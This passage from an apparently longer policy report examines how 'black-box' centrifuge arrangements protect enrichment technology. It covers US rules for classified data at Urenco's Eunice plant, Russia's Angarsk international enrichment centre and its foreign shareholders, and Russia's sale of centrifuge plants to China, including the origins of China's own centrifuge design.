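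The reply's distribution list, however, places LES's vice president for licensing, who had submitted the study, at Exelon, one of the utility partners. So at least one person with ties to a partner apparently handled confidential information about the machines, as an officer of LES. This suggests that the barrier depended more on each person's role and what they had signed than on which company had sent them, though it doesn't show that he or Exelon saw a rotor design.

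The same list includes a representative of USEC, the American enrichment company that was developing a rival centrifuge. USEC received only the letter, which describes the study without revealing its contents, but its presence on the list helps explain why ETC cared about commercial secrecy as well as security. The 1992 and 2011 agreements forbid the US government to use transferred information for commercial or other purposes outside the agreement without the European governments' consent. Without this restriction, American officials familiar with Urenco's centrifuge could have helped an American competitor.

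The 1990 agreement allowed the NRC to show protected documents to people outside government when the licensing process required it, under restrictions on disclosure. For example, an opponent contesting a safety claim might need to see the evidence behind it. In principle, members of the public could therefore have more access to protected information than an ordinary shareholder.

Once construction had begun, the NRC also had to supervise the protection of classified matter at the site. Its web page *Louisiana Energy Services (LES) Gas Centrifuge Facility*, archived in September 2008, records that in January 2008 the NRC approved separate protection plans for LES and for ETUS, ETC's American subsidiary. The operator and the technology holder were therefore each accountable to the NRC for the classified matter they held.

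The Department of Energy did part of this work at first. DeVault, one of its managers, reviewed LES's plans for classified computer networks in 2011. The department's *Interagency Agreement Closeout* (2020) explained that it would withdraw in March 2021 and leave the remaining tasks to the NRC. Later that year the NRC gave LES interim permission to run its classified networks, under conditions described in the NRC's *Summary of Closed Call Held with Louisiana Energy Services d.b.a. Urenco USA*. The official who gives such permission must be a US government employee, according to an NRC presentation on classified systems. Urenco therefore needs a US official's approval to run the computers at Eunice that hold its group's secrets.

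This supervision has found at least one failure. In September 2019 the NRC cited LES because someone had left confidential matter outside an approved safe or cabinet and then removed it from the site. The case involved an ETUS employee working as a contractor, according to *2019 Fuel Cycle Facilities*, an NRC list of enforcement actions. ETUS belongs to the technology holder, so the risk here came from inside the group that the black box protects.

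### Why Urenco needs permission to see its own data

Operators of the centrifuges at Eunice, New Mexico, record how the machines perform, how often they fail and what a failed machine looks like. American law may class these records as Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines to cover information about nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to generate energy. The definition does not depend on who designed the equipment, so it can cover what operators at Eunice learn from running a Dutch or German centrifuge.

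Urenco would normally compare results from all its plants, but if LES sends a Restricted Data record to a colleague at Almelo, it may be giving nuclear secrets to a foreign country. Section 144a of the Atomic Energy Act governs such communication, and both the 1992 and 2011 agreements rule it out. However, they also say that Urenco's access to data from the plant does not count as communication under that section.

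The two provisions are compatible only if the data contains nothing new to Urenco. The annex to the Paris Agreement requires officials to confirm that the data conveys "only information that is not new to ETC or, as appropriate, URENCO or AREVA". If the company has already seen the same kind of result in Europe, the United States has revealed nothing to it. The negotiators called the chance that a plant would produce something new "a remote possibility", but they wrote several pages of procedure for that case.

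The restriction covers data generated at the American plant. Urenco keeps access to the technology it sent there, and an agreed minute to the 1992 text confirms that the governments and Urenco may use data generated elsewhere as before.

### How a Technology Guide works

American officials need to know what the company has already seen to decide whether a result is new, so the company supplies a Technology Guide, which the US government has to review and accept. For each type of classified data the plant is likely to produce, the guide gives the highest and lowest values the company expects, a narrower range for average performance, and a description of how results may differ from that average. It also covers faults, defects and what people might learn from a failed centrifuge.

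The company has to support these ranges with records from its other plants, including their "most extreme and infrequent incidents". It may add results from prototypes and computer models if the technology is proven. With American approval, it can update the guide as it gains experience outside the United States, but the new ranges apply only to data generated afterwards.

Urenco has a reason to make the ranges as wide as it can, because data inside them can leave the United States. To protect American data, the procedure requires Urenco to justify a wide range by showing American officials the worst things that have happened at its European plants.

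In a hypothetical case, Urenco has built a second American plant, which the Paris Agreement covers. A cooling fault there makes the centrifuges in one cascade fail unusually fast, and an engineer at Urenco's Dutch plant asks for the month's performance report.

Before anything leaves the plant, a derivative classifier has to compare the report with the guide. The classifier is a plant employee or contractor, but must be a US citizen approved by the NRC. Only the failure rate falls outside the expected ranges, because it is higher than any rate in the guide. The classifier withholds that figure from the report and sends it to the US government through the NRC. The rest of the report may go to the Netherlands, also through the NRC.

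American officials then decide whether the failure rate might be new to Urenco. If they think it might be, they consult one or more of the European governments "without disclosing the data itself". The officials might say that the data concerns machine failures after a loss of cooling, without giving the rate. Urenco would search its records for a similar event and, through its governments, show the Americans what it found. If an old report from Almelo describes failures at the same rate, the officials can release the American figure, because Urenco already had equivalent information.

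If Urenco finds nothing comparable, the figure stays in the United States. The governments then consider whether the cooling system is likely to fail again and produce more new data. If the failure was a single accident, they need take no further action. If it is likely to recur, the US government has to find a practical way to keep the new data in the country or seek an agreement authorising its release under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear cooperation with other countries.

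The classifier might also have missed the figure and sent the whole report. The NRC therefore audits the transfers every year or at some other interval, comparing "a broad random sampling" of the data with the guide. If an auditor finds the high failure rate in the sample and the US government thinks it may be new, the same consultation begins. By then the Dutch engineer has read the figure, but the audit can prevent a second mistake and may discourage careless classification.

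### How much the procedure stops

When Urenco is consulted about failures after a cooling fault, it learns that its American plant has had such a fault and that the result was unusual. An experienced engineer could guess a good deal from that, even without the number.

A larger weakness is the presence of the technology holder's own staff. ETC and Urenco may have people at the plant to give technical support, and according to the annex this limits what a classifier can do. A Urenco specialist who helped to deal with the cooling fault would already know how many machines failed. The procedure works much better on written data sent abroad than on what visiting experts see for themselves.

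It also hinders centrifuge development. Routine data passes easily because the guide already covers it, but the classifier has to stop unexpected results, which are the ones designers learn most from. A fault that appeared first in America could remain unknown to the people best able to correct it, at least until the governments agreed to release the information.

Several of the rules in the invented case do not apply at Eunice, because the governments tightened them between 1992 and 2011.

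| Point | 1992 annex, for Eunice | 2011 annex, for later plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the guide | Urenco | The four European governments, through ETC and, where appropriate, Urenco or Areva |
| Who may act as classifier | Anyone the NRC approves | A US citizen the NRC approves |
| Whom US officials consult about a reading the classifier has held | Urenco and its three governments | One or more of the four governments |
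| What happens to new data | The US withholds it from Urenco, unless Urenco has already had access to it | The US withholds it from any company to which it is new |
| Limits by nationality inside ETC | None | French nationals may not see data new to Areva; British, German and Dutch nationals may not see data new to Urenco |

The 1992 version makes an exception for data that Urenco has already seen, which makes it more realistic about staff on the site and easier to satisfy. American security rules may in practice require a US citizen as classifier at Eunice too, but the treaty does not.

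The last row of the table reflects ETC's divided ownership. If a reading is familiar to Urenco from its long experience but new to Areva, which started its first centrifuge plant only in 2011, ETC may receive it but must keep it from its French staff. The 1992 annex has no such rule because ETC did not exist when the governments wrote it. The annex provides for access by Urenco and its three governments, but does not make clear how a half-French centrifuge maker should handle data from Eunice.

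The NRC does not appear to have published its audit results. The agreements therefore show how officials meant to control the data, but not how often a classifier has withheld information or whether an auditor has ever found a mistake.

### Eunice, Idaho and Oak Ridge

No plant has yet operated under the Paris Agreement. The most likely first was Areva's Eagle Rock Enrichment Facility in Idaho, which received its NRC licence in October 2011. Areva suspended the project two months later, before the agreement entered into force on 31 January 2012, and never built the plant.

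Eunice remains the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States. Power Magazine's coverage page on the company, *Louisiana Energy Services*, describes a new plant on the site that will add 2.1 million SWU a year, an increase of nearly 50 per cent. Urenco is paying for the multibillion-dollar project with private money. Power Magazine also reports Energy Information Administration figures showing that US reactor operators bought 15 million SWU in 2024. Only 19 per cent was of American origin, and 20 per cent came from Russia. The Paris Agreement excludes the facility "located at Eunice", so the 1992 rules most likely cover the new building as well.

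Urenco USA is also moving to uranium enriched to between 5 and 10 per cent, above the usual level for reactor fuel. It planned to start commercial production in mid-2026, according to a company announcement cited by the WISE Uranium Project, which tracks the industry. The NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; National Enrichment Facility; Exemption* (2026) permits shipments of 40 to 50 cylinders to a single customer in 2026 and 2027. In *Affidavit*, Lorskulsint asked the NRC on LES's behalf to withhold the description of the necessary changes from the public.

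This could be a harder test of the Technology Guide than a cooling fault. The guide is based on what Urenco has seen at its other plants. If Eunice runs its cascades in a way that the European plants have not, some results may fall outside the expected ranges, and Urenco may have no European record to show that they are familiar. Urenco could rely partly on prototypes and computer models, which the 1992 annex allows. Much of the classified data may not change, however, because operators can reach a higher concentration by rearranging the gas flow between machines without altering the machines.

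Orano, Areva's successor, returned to the American market in September 2024, when it announced plans for a centrifuge plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Department of Energy is supporting new enrichment capacity with orders worth $2.7 billion, and it awarded Orano $900 million of that in January 2026. Orano had no NRC licence for the site at the time, and the award does not exempt it from the licensing review, hearing and pre-operation inspection that Urenco went through at Eunice.

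The Paris Agreement should apply at Oak Ridge, because it covers Areva's legal successors and the plant would use ETC's machines. Orano would then own a plant whose centrifuge design it is not allowed to see as a shareholder. American officials would see enough of the design to license the machines, and they could stop Orano's staff in France from receiving data that was new to the company. Unlike the utilities that left LES, Orano would be a long-term owner without access to the design, so Oak Ridge could provide some of the evidence that Eunice does not.

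## What did foreign shareholders in Russia's Angarsk centre receive?

At Tricastin and Eunice, ETC had to hide the design of its centrifuges from people who worked near them. Russia avoided this problem at Angarsk, in eastern Siberia, by selling foreign partners shares in the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, a company that had no centrifuges and bought enrichment from the plant next door. For 2.6 million roubles, about $100,000 or less, a foreign member got a tenth of the company and the right to buy 60,000 SWU a year at market prices. Only Ukraine seems to have used this right, and it imposed sanctions on the centre in 2023.

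### From an offer to Iran to a company in Siberia

The idea grew out of Russia's attempts to settle the dispute over Iran's enrichment programme. Loukianova's late-2008 study, *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, reports that in November 2005 Russia's foreign minister offered Iran joint ownership of an enrichment venture. Plants in Russia would have enriched Iranian uranium, and Russia hoped Iran would stop enriching at home. Iran dismissed the offer.

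On 25 January 2006, President Vladimir Putin made a more general proposal at a summit of former Soviet states in St Petersburg, calling for a network of international centres under IAEA control to provide enrichment, spent fuel management, training and reactor research. Russia and Kazakhstan signed an agreement to found the enrichment centre on 10 May 2007. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) reprints the agreement alongside a history of the project by Anton Khlopkov, a Russian nuclear policy specialist.

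The centre is a joint-stock company under Russian law. It began with capital of 26 million roubles, then about $1 million. Tenex, Russia's state uranium exporter, took 90 per cent, and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, took 10 per cent. Tenex handed its shares to Rosatom in October 2009. Russia planned to sell more shares to newcomers but to keep at least 50 per cent plus one share. Loukianova puts the minimum at 51 per cent.

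A new member needed the consent of every existing member and an agreement between governments, so joining took years. The Kyiv Post reported that Russia approved Ukraine's entry in early 2009, but Kazakhstan only that December. Ukraine's state concern Nuclear Fuel became a shareholder on 5 October 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). It bought existing shares from Rosatom, so its payment added nothing to the centre's capital.

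Armenia signed an agreement with Russia in February 2008 but completed its purchase of shares only in late May 2012. A news report reprinted in the WISE Uranium Project's *New Uranium Conversion/Enrichment and Nuclear Fuel Plant Projects* (2021) put the price at 2.6 million roubles, then worth $77,530. Russia's share fell to 70 per cent.

| Foreign shareholder | Company holding the shares | Stake and price | Date of entry | Published use of the supply right |
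|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Kazatomprom | 10%, 2.6 million roubles | 2007, as co-founder | None |
| Ukraine | Nuclear Fuel | 10%, 2.6 million roubles | October 2010 | 60,000 SWU a year in the mid-2010s |
| Armenia | Armenian Nuclear Power Plant | 10%, 2.6 million roubles | May 2012 | None |

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is finally joining the Angarsk center* (January 2010) cited an estimate that Ukraine's stake would cost $200 million, over two thousand times what Ukraine paid. The stake did not include any part of an enrichment plant, for which $200 million might have been a plausible price.

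Rosatom also sought members beyond these three. Uzbekistan declined in 2007, and a government source said the country's views differed from Russia's on many issues. Rosatom reportedly suggested that India invest, but the Russian government then decided to admit only members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which excluded India. Mongolia was supposed to sign an agreement on 1 November 2010, and Jordan and Vietnam were in talks in 2011. The IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*, the agency's summary of the project, lists only Russia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia as members.

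### A company without centrifuges

The separation at Angarsk depends on the centrifuges belonging to the Angarsk Electrolysis Chemical Complex, a Russian enrichment plant, rather than to the centre. The plant's own staff run them. It had a capacity of about 2.6 million SWU a year when the centre opened, and it reserved 600,000 SWU of this, just under a quarter, for orders from the centre. The plant enriches customers' uranium, and the centre handles the contracts, customs papers and shipping.

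Article 9 of the founding agreement forbids Russia to transfer enrichment technology to the foreign members or to the centre itself, even with a 90 per cent Russian shareholding in the centre. The ban covers equipment, materials, and design and engineering solutions, "both in aggregate or in parts". The rule is simpler to apply than the one at ETC because nobody at the centre needed to know how a centrifuge worked.

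Some of the centre's work still required access to state secrets, and in October 2008 the FSB, Russia's security service, gave it a five-year licence for that work. Article 12 of the agreement forbids passing such secrets to the other government. Presumably the centre's Russian staff needed the licence to deal with the plant and were not allowed to share what they learned with the foreign shareholders.

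The founders had considered giving the centre enrichment capacity of its own. In *International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC) in Angarsk (Russia)*, a paper for an industry meeting, Ruchkin (2007) expected that the centre would at first only place orders with the plant. The plant might later exchange some of its capacity for shares in the centre, and the shareholders might then pay for new cascades. Yudin mentions a plan for the centre to buy up to 25 per cent of the plant. In early 2011 this was still only a plan, and Khlopkov called the centre's lack of its own capacity the project's most serious shortcoming because it made membership less attractive to customers.

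Russia would have kept the know-how to itself under any of these plans. An investor in new cascades would have been in a similar position to Areva at Tricastin, except that a Russian company would also have operated the cascades.

### What a tenth of the company was worth

Each 10 per cent stake carried a right to 60,000 SWU a year. At the concentrations used in the earlier example, that is enough to make about 8.7 tonnes of reactor fuel material from 80 tonnes of natural uranium. On Khlopkov's figures, the centre's 600,000 SWU could refuel five or six large reactors, so one member's quota would cover about half of one reactor's refuelling.

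The quota was more useful to some members than to others. Armenia has a single reactor of about 400 megawatts, and 60,000 SWU a year should have met its needs. The same amount was only about 4 per cent of what Ukraine's 15 reactors required. Kazakhstan had closed its only power reactor in 1999, and it could not make money from its quota because members could not resell the centre's product on the open market. A member could ask for more than its quota if others, mainly Russia, left theirs unused.

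Members paid the market price for enrichment, so their stake gave them no discount, but it did entitle them to dividends. Russia described these as an economic incentive when it presented the centre to other governments in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007). Neither Rosatom nor the centre appears to have published the amount of any dividends paid. The centre had completed only one delivery by early 2011, so it can't have had much profit to share by then.

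The members had unequal influence. A 10 per cent shareholder could attend meetings, learn about the centre's business and vote, but Russia could outvote all the others together. A Joint Consultative Commission, with equal numbers of Russian and Kazakh members, considered disputes over the agreement, but it had to act unanimously and could only make recommendations. Kazakhstan's greatest power was over admissions. New members needed its consent, and Ukraine waited most of 2009 to get it.

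Members did not have to give up the right to enrich in return. Ruchkin listed discouraging members from developing their own enrichment as one of the centre's main objectives, and a draft of the agreement admitted only countries without enrichment plants. During discussions at the IAEA, several governments, including Kazakhstan's and Ukraine's, objected to giving up the right to enrich. Shortly before the signing, the negotiators removed the condition and instead gave priority to countries without enrichment programmes. The founding agreement does not require members to forgo enrichment, and Khlopkov states explicitly that they remained free to enrich, although Loukianova wrote in 2008 that the centre's charter still required them to forgo it.

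### What visitors could see

In late 2006, the Russian government took the plant off a list of sites with severely restricted access so that the centre could open there. An IAEA delegation visited in March 2007. Russia also invited foreign journalists and nuclear specialists to tour the site, although environmental groups complained that the plant's managers told them little.

The agreement promised shareholders less than regular access. Their representatives could enter the plant's grounds on the centre's business, as far as Russian law allowed, and the two governments could add further rules. Khlopkov states that specialists from the member countries would have no access to enrichment technology. A Ukrainian official could therefore check on a delivery or attend a board meeting without going near the enrichment machines.

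IAEA inspectors did not regularly inspect the machines either. Russia made both the plant and the centre eligible for inspection in December 2007, but as a nuclear-weapon state it did not have to accept inspections, and the IAEA had little money for them. The agency also had less to learn at Angarsk because it had already developed methods for inspecting Russian centrifuge plants at a plant Russia built in China. In July 2010 it selected only the centre's storage building for inspection, which holds a fuel reserve that Russia keeps under an agreement with the IAEA. Inspectors made their first full inspection on 13 December 2010.

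A leaked US diplomatic cable from August 2009, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, suggests that this order was expected. Tenex officials had told the Americans that inspections would begin with the reserve. The IAEA chose the store, so it could verify the uranium in the cylinders but not how the plant next door had used its centrifuges.

### What the centre delivered

The centre completed its first delivery of enriched uranium in December 2008. The delivery tested the arrangements with the plant, Russian customs and the port of St Petersburg, and the centre never named the customer in its reports. In February 2011, the centre still had no other delivery contract.

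The centre's regular business began with Ukraine. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* reported in 2012 that Nuclear Fuel had signed a contract and expected the first shipment by the end of the year. In 2016 a manager at Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear power company, told Nuclear Engineering International that the country was buying 60,000 SWU a year from the centre and planned to extend the contract. That amount matched the annual quota that came with a 10 per cent stake.

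In September 2016 the centre's director hoped to make the fifth commercial delivery by November, and blamed difficulties on the Ukrainian side for a short delay. At 60,000 SWU each, five deliveries would total 300,000 SWU, enough to refuel a large reactor two or three times. This is an upper estimate for those years because it assumes the fifth delivery arrived and the earlier ones were all full-sized. No later deliveries appear in the published record.

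Nuclear Engineering International explained that Nuclear Fuel sent uranium concentrate to the centre, which had it enriched and sold the product to TVEL, Rosatom's fuel company. TVEL then made it into fuel for Ukraine's reactors. Ukraine had planned to receive enriched uranium directly at its own fuel factory, to be built with Russian help and opened in 2015. In 2016 the centre was still selling to TVEL, so Ukraine had a claim on enriched uranium but received finished Russian fuel.

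Armenia and Kazakhstan do not appear to have announced any deliveries. Armenia could have received some as part of its ordinary fuel supply from Russia, where outsiders would find them hard to notice.

### Kazakhstan's larger share at Novouralsk

Kazakhstan's more valuable enrichment deal was with another company, the Uranium Enrichment Centre, whose similar name has caused a lot of confusion. Kazatomprom and Tenex founded it as equal partners in October 2006 and planned to build a plant at Angarsk that could process 6,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year. In July 2010 they replaced this plan with a purchase of shares in an existing plant at Novouralsk in the Urals, according to a notice from Kazakhstan's stock exchange (KASE, *Russia's OJSC UEIP will take part in Russian-Kazakh project center*, 2010).

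The joint company, in which TVEL was now the Russian partner, bought 25 per cent plus one share of the Novouralsk plant. TVEL said the company could supply up to 5 million SWU a year, starting with 300,000 before the end of the first year, according to Tengrinews' *KazAtomProm Nuclear Company and Russia’s TVEL buy into the Ural Electrochemical Plant*. Half of this industrial capacity would be about 40 times Kazakhstan's quota at the Angarsk centre. The joint company was the first with foreign ownership to hold part of a Russian enrichment plant.

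Kazatomprom had acquired an interest in the plant's profits and a claim on its output, but it could not use them to compete with Russia. The joint company was to buy enriched uranium from the plant at prices in line with what other customers paid, and could sell it only under a marketing agreement between its two shareholders.

In January 2020 Kazatomprom announced that it would sell all but one share of its half to TVEL for 6.253 billion roubles, about $100 million. It cited market conditions and its own strategy. The sale closed soon afterwards, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war and the sanctions that followed cannot explain the sale. Kazakhstan and Russia both remained active in the Angarsk centre, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020).

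Kazatomprom's single share preserved its access to Russian enrichment under terms already agreed with TVEL, World Nuclear News reported in *Kazatomprom to sell stake in enrichment JV*. Kazatomprom could therefore take $100 million out of the business and keep its right to buy enrichment. That right came from a contract that required it to remain a shareholder, and evidently had little to do with how much it had invested.

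### Was a share better than a purchase contract?

Ruchkin argued that membership would make supply more secure because the centre would diversify a country's suppliers, the governments involved would support the centre's work with export licences and other approvals, and Russian centrifuges were reliable and competitive. Small countries could have this security without building plants that their own demand did not justify. Russia made the promise in stronger terms, saying that a country that respected its non-proliferation commitments would receive its enrichment "whatever changes take place in the international situation".

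The project was also cheap, since the centre used existing machines and Russia had spent only about $1 million on new facilities by the end of 2010. Members kept their right to enrich, so governments that suspected larger suppliers of wanting to restrict them had less reason to object.

Diversification is the weakest of these claims. Rosatom controlled the centre and the plant, and its subsidiary TVEL bought the uranium and made the fuel. A country that already bought fuel from TVEL gained another contract with the same state corporation. Loukianova wrote in 2008 that Russia still had to persuade potential customers that the centre was politically reliable and worth the money.

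Ukraine could have bought the same 60,000 SWU at the same market price through an ordinary purchase contract. The stake added a vote, possible dividends and a claim to a fixed share of reserved capacity. That claim could be valuable if enrichment became scarce, because an ordinary customer might then find the plant's capacity already sold. Ukraine never needed that protection in the years of its known deliveries.

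The agreement gives a member little help if Russia refuses to deliver. The enriched uranium is on Russian territory and cannot leave without Russia's permission. A government could complain to the commission, where Russia's representatives can block any recommendation, and then negotiate with Russia directly. The agreement does not provide for arbitration or compensation. A commercial contract might give a buyer more legal protection, although no court could easily make a state release uranium.

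The centre is also unlikely to have stopped any country from building an enrichment plant. None of its three foreign members has built one, but Armenia and Kazakhstan had no obvious need for their own plant. Ukraine is a stronger candidate because it had considered enriching uranium before it joined, but its quota was so small that it could hardly have replaced a national plant.

### What happened after 2014 and 2022

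The centre kept supplying Ukraine after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine. Two years later the Ukrainians were planning to extend the contract. This counts against the fear that the host would stop deliveries at the first serious dispute, though Russia also had reasons to continue, since Ukraine was a large customer for TVEL's fuel.

On 28 January 2014, during the political crisis in Kyiv, Ukraine's nuclear regulator banned trains carrying nuclear fuel products. *Rosatom to supply nuclear fuel to foreign partners despite events in Ukraine* (2014), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, said that TVEL would send fuel to Slovakia by air instead. A Russian supply guarantee was of limited use to a customer if the fuel could not cross the countries in between.

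After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine no longer wanted what the guarantee offered. On 5 February 2023 it sanctioned the centre for fifty years, according to BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)*, an entry in a Ukrainian sanctions database. A Ukrainian state concern had bought a tenth of the centre in 2010. It is unclear whether the concern still holds the shares, but at the price it paid, losing them would cost Ukraine very little.

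Ukraine replaced Russian enrichment with a purchase contract. In November 2023 Energoatom signed an agreement with Urenco for enriched uranium until 2035, with an option to continue until 2043 (Energoatom, 2023). In June 2026 Britain confirmed a £210 million loan guarantee to support these supplies over the following two years (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, 2026). Ukraine has no stake in Urenco and relies on a long contract and the support of a friendly government, both of which matter more to its reactors than the Angarsk shares did.

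Russia has shown that it will restrict enriched uranium exports for political reasons. After the United States passed a law against imports of Russian uranium, Russia banned exports of enriched uranium to the country except under individual licences. Russia had supplied 27 per cent of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2023, more than any other foreign supplier, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia 'ready to keep supplying enriched uranium to USA'*. The United States was not a member of the Angarsk centre, so this doesn't prove that Russia would treat a shareholder the same way. But it shows that Russia can decide on each shipment separately, and nothing in the founding agreement would clearly stop it from doing so to a member.

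Kazakhstan may be the next member to learn how useful its quota is. Its voters backed nuclear power in an October 2024 referendum, and the country now plans a plant with two Rosatom reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium and Nuclear Power in Kazakhstan*. If Kazakhstan is still entitled to 60,000 SWU a year when the reactors start, that would cover about half the needs of one large reactor. The founding agreement renews automatically every ten years, and either founding government had to give notice by August 2026 to leave in August 2027. If neither did, the agreement will run until 2037.

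## Have black-box plants kept the know-how from spreading?

No published evidence shows that a customer took a centrifuge design out of a plant supplied as a black box. The closest case is China, which bought four centrifuge plants from Russia without receiving the design. By 2020, China's own centrifuges, which were probably influenced by the Russian machines, had about four times the capacity of those plants. The leak that did spread centrifuges to other countries began with A. Q. Khan, who was an employee of a subcontractor to the Urenco programme, not a customer.

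### What Russia sold to China

Russia sold the plants because it needed money. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin 2004) reports that the country's enrichment industry was working at little more than half of capacity in the early 1990s. Russia and China signed their agreement on 18 December 1992, in a package that included Russian power reactors for China. The first plant, at Hanzhong in Shaanxi province, cost about $150 million, had a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, and opened in two phases. A third phase followed at Lanzhou in Gansu province, and a fourth at Hanzhong.

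*China's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Zhang 2015) is the most detailed public account of China's enrichment plants. China publishes no capacity figures, so Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, estimated many of them from satellite images, Chinese publications and conversations with Chinese experts. The table lists the civilian centrifuge plants he believed were running in 2015.

| Plant | Centrifuges from | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Start of operation |
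|---|---|---|---|
| Hanzhong 1 | Russia, phase I | 0.2 | February 1997 |
| Hanzhong 2 | Russia, phase II | 0.3 | January 1999 |
| Lanzhou 1 | Russia, phase III | 0.5 | July 2001 |
| Lanzhou 2 | China | 0.5 | July 2010 |
| Lanzhou 3 | China | 0.5 | December 2012 |
| Hanzhong 3 | Russia, phase IV | 0.5 | 2013, after trials in 2011 |
| Emeishan 1 | China | 0.8 | About 2013 |
| Hanzhong 4 | China | 1.2 | About 2014 |

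Other accounts date the first two Russian phases a few months earlier or later.

When the second phase of the Hanzhong plant was still unfinished, Nuclear Engineering International reported that the plant was a turnkey project with no transfer of technology to China. According to *Russia-China Cooperation in Nuclear Energy* (Aladko, 2023), a paper for the Russian think tank PIR Center, the treaty required China to protect the equipment and documents, keep them on its own territory, and obtain Russia's written consent before sharing confidential data with anyone else. In 1993 the two sides also agreed on rules for handling confidential information and regular visits by Russian specialists. The 1992 agreement allowed them to consider a sale of the technology later, but Aladko reports no sale.

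The physical barrier seems to have been weaker than the legal one. Russia covered some sensitive equipment to hide its design, but not the centrifuges, according to Bukharin. Each centrifuge still had its own housing, so operators did not necessarily see a rotor. But Chinese companies built the plants and Chinese staff have run them ever since, with Russia supplying the machines and technical help. At Georges Besse II, by contrast, ETC kept control of the building where its staff assembled the centrifuges.

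Russia also protected itself by selling older centrifuges. Its atomic energy minister, Victor Mikhailov, described the technology sent to China as 15 years old and said that Russia's own plants would move by 2000 to machines with 1.5 to 2 times the capacity. Zhang identifies the centrifuges in the first three phases as Russia's sixth generation, and Russia had begun installing the seventh at home by 1997. One Russian who worked on the project was still uneasy, and told Bukharin in 2000, "we are doing this at our own peril; but the money is good."

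### China's own centrifuges

The China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company that runs China's enrichment plants, produced its first centrifuge at a research institute in Tianjin in 2002, five years after the first Russian plant opened. In June 2007 it began building a demonstration plant at Lanzhou, next to the Russian one, and the new plant started up in July 2010. Three years later CNNC announced that it could design, make and operate centrifuges without outside help.

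The first Chinese machines may have entered service earlier. Zhang identified a smaller building near Emeishan, finished by March 2009, as a possible centrifuge plant for military or mixed use. He thought it could have been built as a pilot plant around 2006.

According to Zhang's figures, Chinese machines supplied two-thirds of the country's civilian centrifuge capacity of 4.5 million SWU a year by 2015. NPEC's *How much nuclear weapons material might China make*, which presents a later study by Zhang, puts total capacity at about 7.8 million SWU a year in 2020. CNNC completed two more large plants in 2023, according to *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* (Zhang 2023).

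China went from buying Russia's enrichment plants to competing with Russia. Yevgeny Adamov, who followed Mikhailov as minister, had offered to build "as many uranium enrichment plants in China as the Chinese want", but China wanted only four. CNNC now intends to sell enrichment abroad as well as meet demand at home, and Aladko cites a forecast that China's share of world capacity will rise from 10 to 25 per cent by 2030 while Russia's falls to 36 per cent.

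Outsiders disagree about how good the Chinese machines are. Zhang estimated the capacity per square metre of floor in the plants' main halls at about 20 SWU for the first three Russian phases and 28 for the Chinese plants. If the machines are stacked similarly, the Chinese model has about 40 per cent more capacity than Russia's sixth generation, which would place it between the seventh and the eighth. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist, estimated only 13 or 14 SWU per square metre in his Arms Control Wonk blog post *China's New Centrifuge Plants* (2013) and concluded that China was well behind.

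The Lanzhou estimates seem to differ because Lewis and Zhang counted the plants differently. Lewis assigned two large halls to a single plant of 500,000 SWU, whereas Zhang treats what appear to be the same halls as two plants of that size. Zhang's reading fits reports of two separate start-ups, in 2010 and 2012. His figures also agree with what CNNC's experts told him, but those experts were not neutral judges of their own machines.

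### Where did the Chinese design come from?

The design may have leaked from the supplied plants. Zhang thinks China's centrifuges likely derive from Russian technology, and writes that CNNC began the "localization" of the imported technology while designing its own machines. He doesn't explain how CNNC's engineers learned what they needed. Aladko states more bluntly that China had already tried to copy the sixth-generation centrifuge. Her only source for this is a 2011 Russian book, and any attempt may have failed.

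Russia was worried about copying. A November 2007 protocol, which prepared for the fourth plant, prohibits China from reproducing or exporting Russian centrifuge plants, components or know-how without permission. An earlier nuclear cooperation agreement had set terms for reproducing what Russia supplied, but the specific ban came five months after CNNC started building its own plant. The ban also gives CNNC a reason to describe its machines as its own work, whatever their origin. In 2018 the company said it had developed its newest generation independently and owned the intellectual property, according to World Nuclear News' *China launches new uranium enrichment centrifuges*.

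If Zhang's performance estimate is right, the Chinese machine is not a plain copy of the sixth generation. CNNC is unlikely to have taken the improvements from Russia's newer models, because those did not reach China until 2009, when the demonstration plant was already under construction. So CNNC's engineers must have been able to improve a centrifuge, however they got the basic design.

China's earlier research is much better documented than any leak. China began working on centrifuges in 1958 and made them a priority in the mid-1970s. Arms Control Wonk reports that China developed a centrifuge in 1981 using material published abroad, and apparently enriched a little uranium before the programme was reorganised between 1983 and 1986. CNNC's Hanzhong site built and ran a pilot plant in the mid-1980s. China therefore had institutes, trained engineers and some operating experience before it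 bought anything from Russia.

However, the pilot plant that came out of that research did not work well, according to Zhang, and in the early 1990s China decided to replace it with a Russian one. The pilot plant also apparently used a different type of centrifuge from the Russian machines. If the later Chinese design follows the Russian type, as Zhang believes, the earlier programme cannot be its only source.

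The third explanation is that CNNC learned from experience with the Russian centrifuges, without needing stolen drawings. From 1997 its staff could watch them run for years and learn how often they failed, how to arrange them and what supporting equipment a large plant needs. Russia trained the staff for this, first on a pilot cascade in 1994 and later, for the fourth plant, in Russia. Most of this knowledge isn't hidden under a black-box arrangement, because operators need it to run the plant. CNNC could use it directly when it built its own plant next door.

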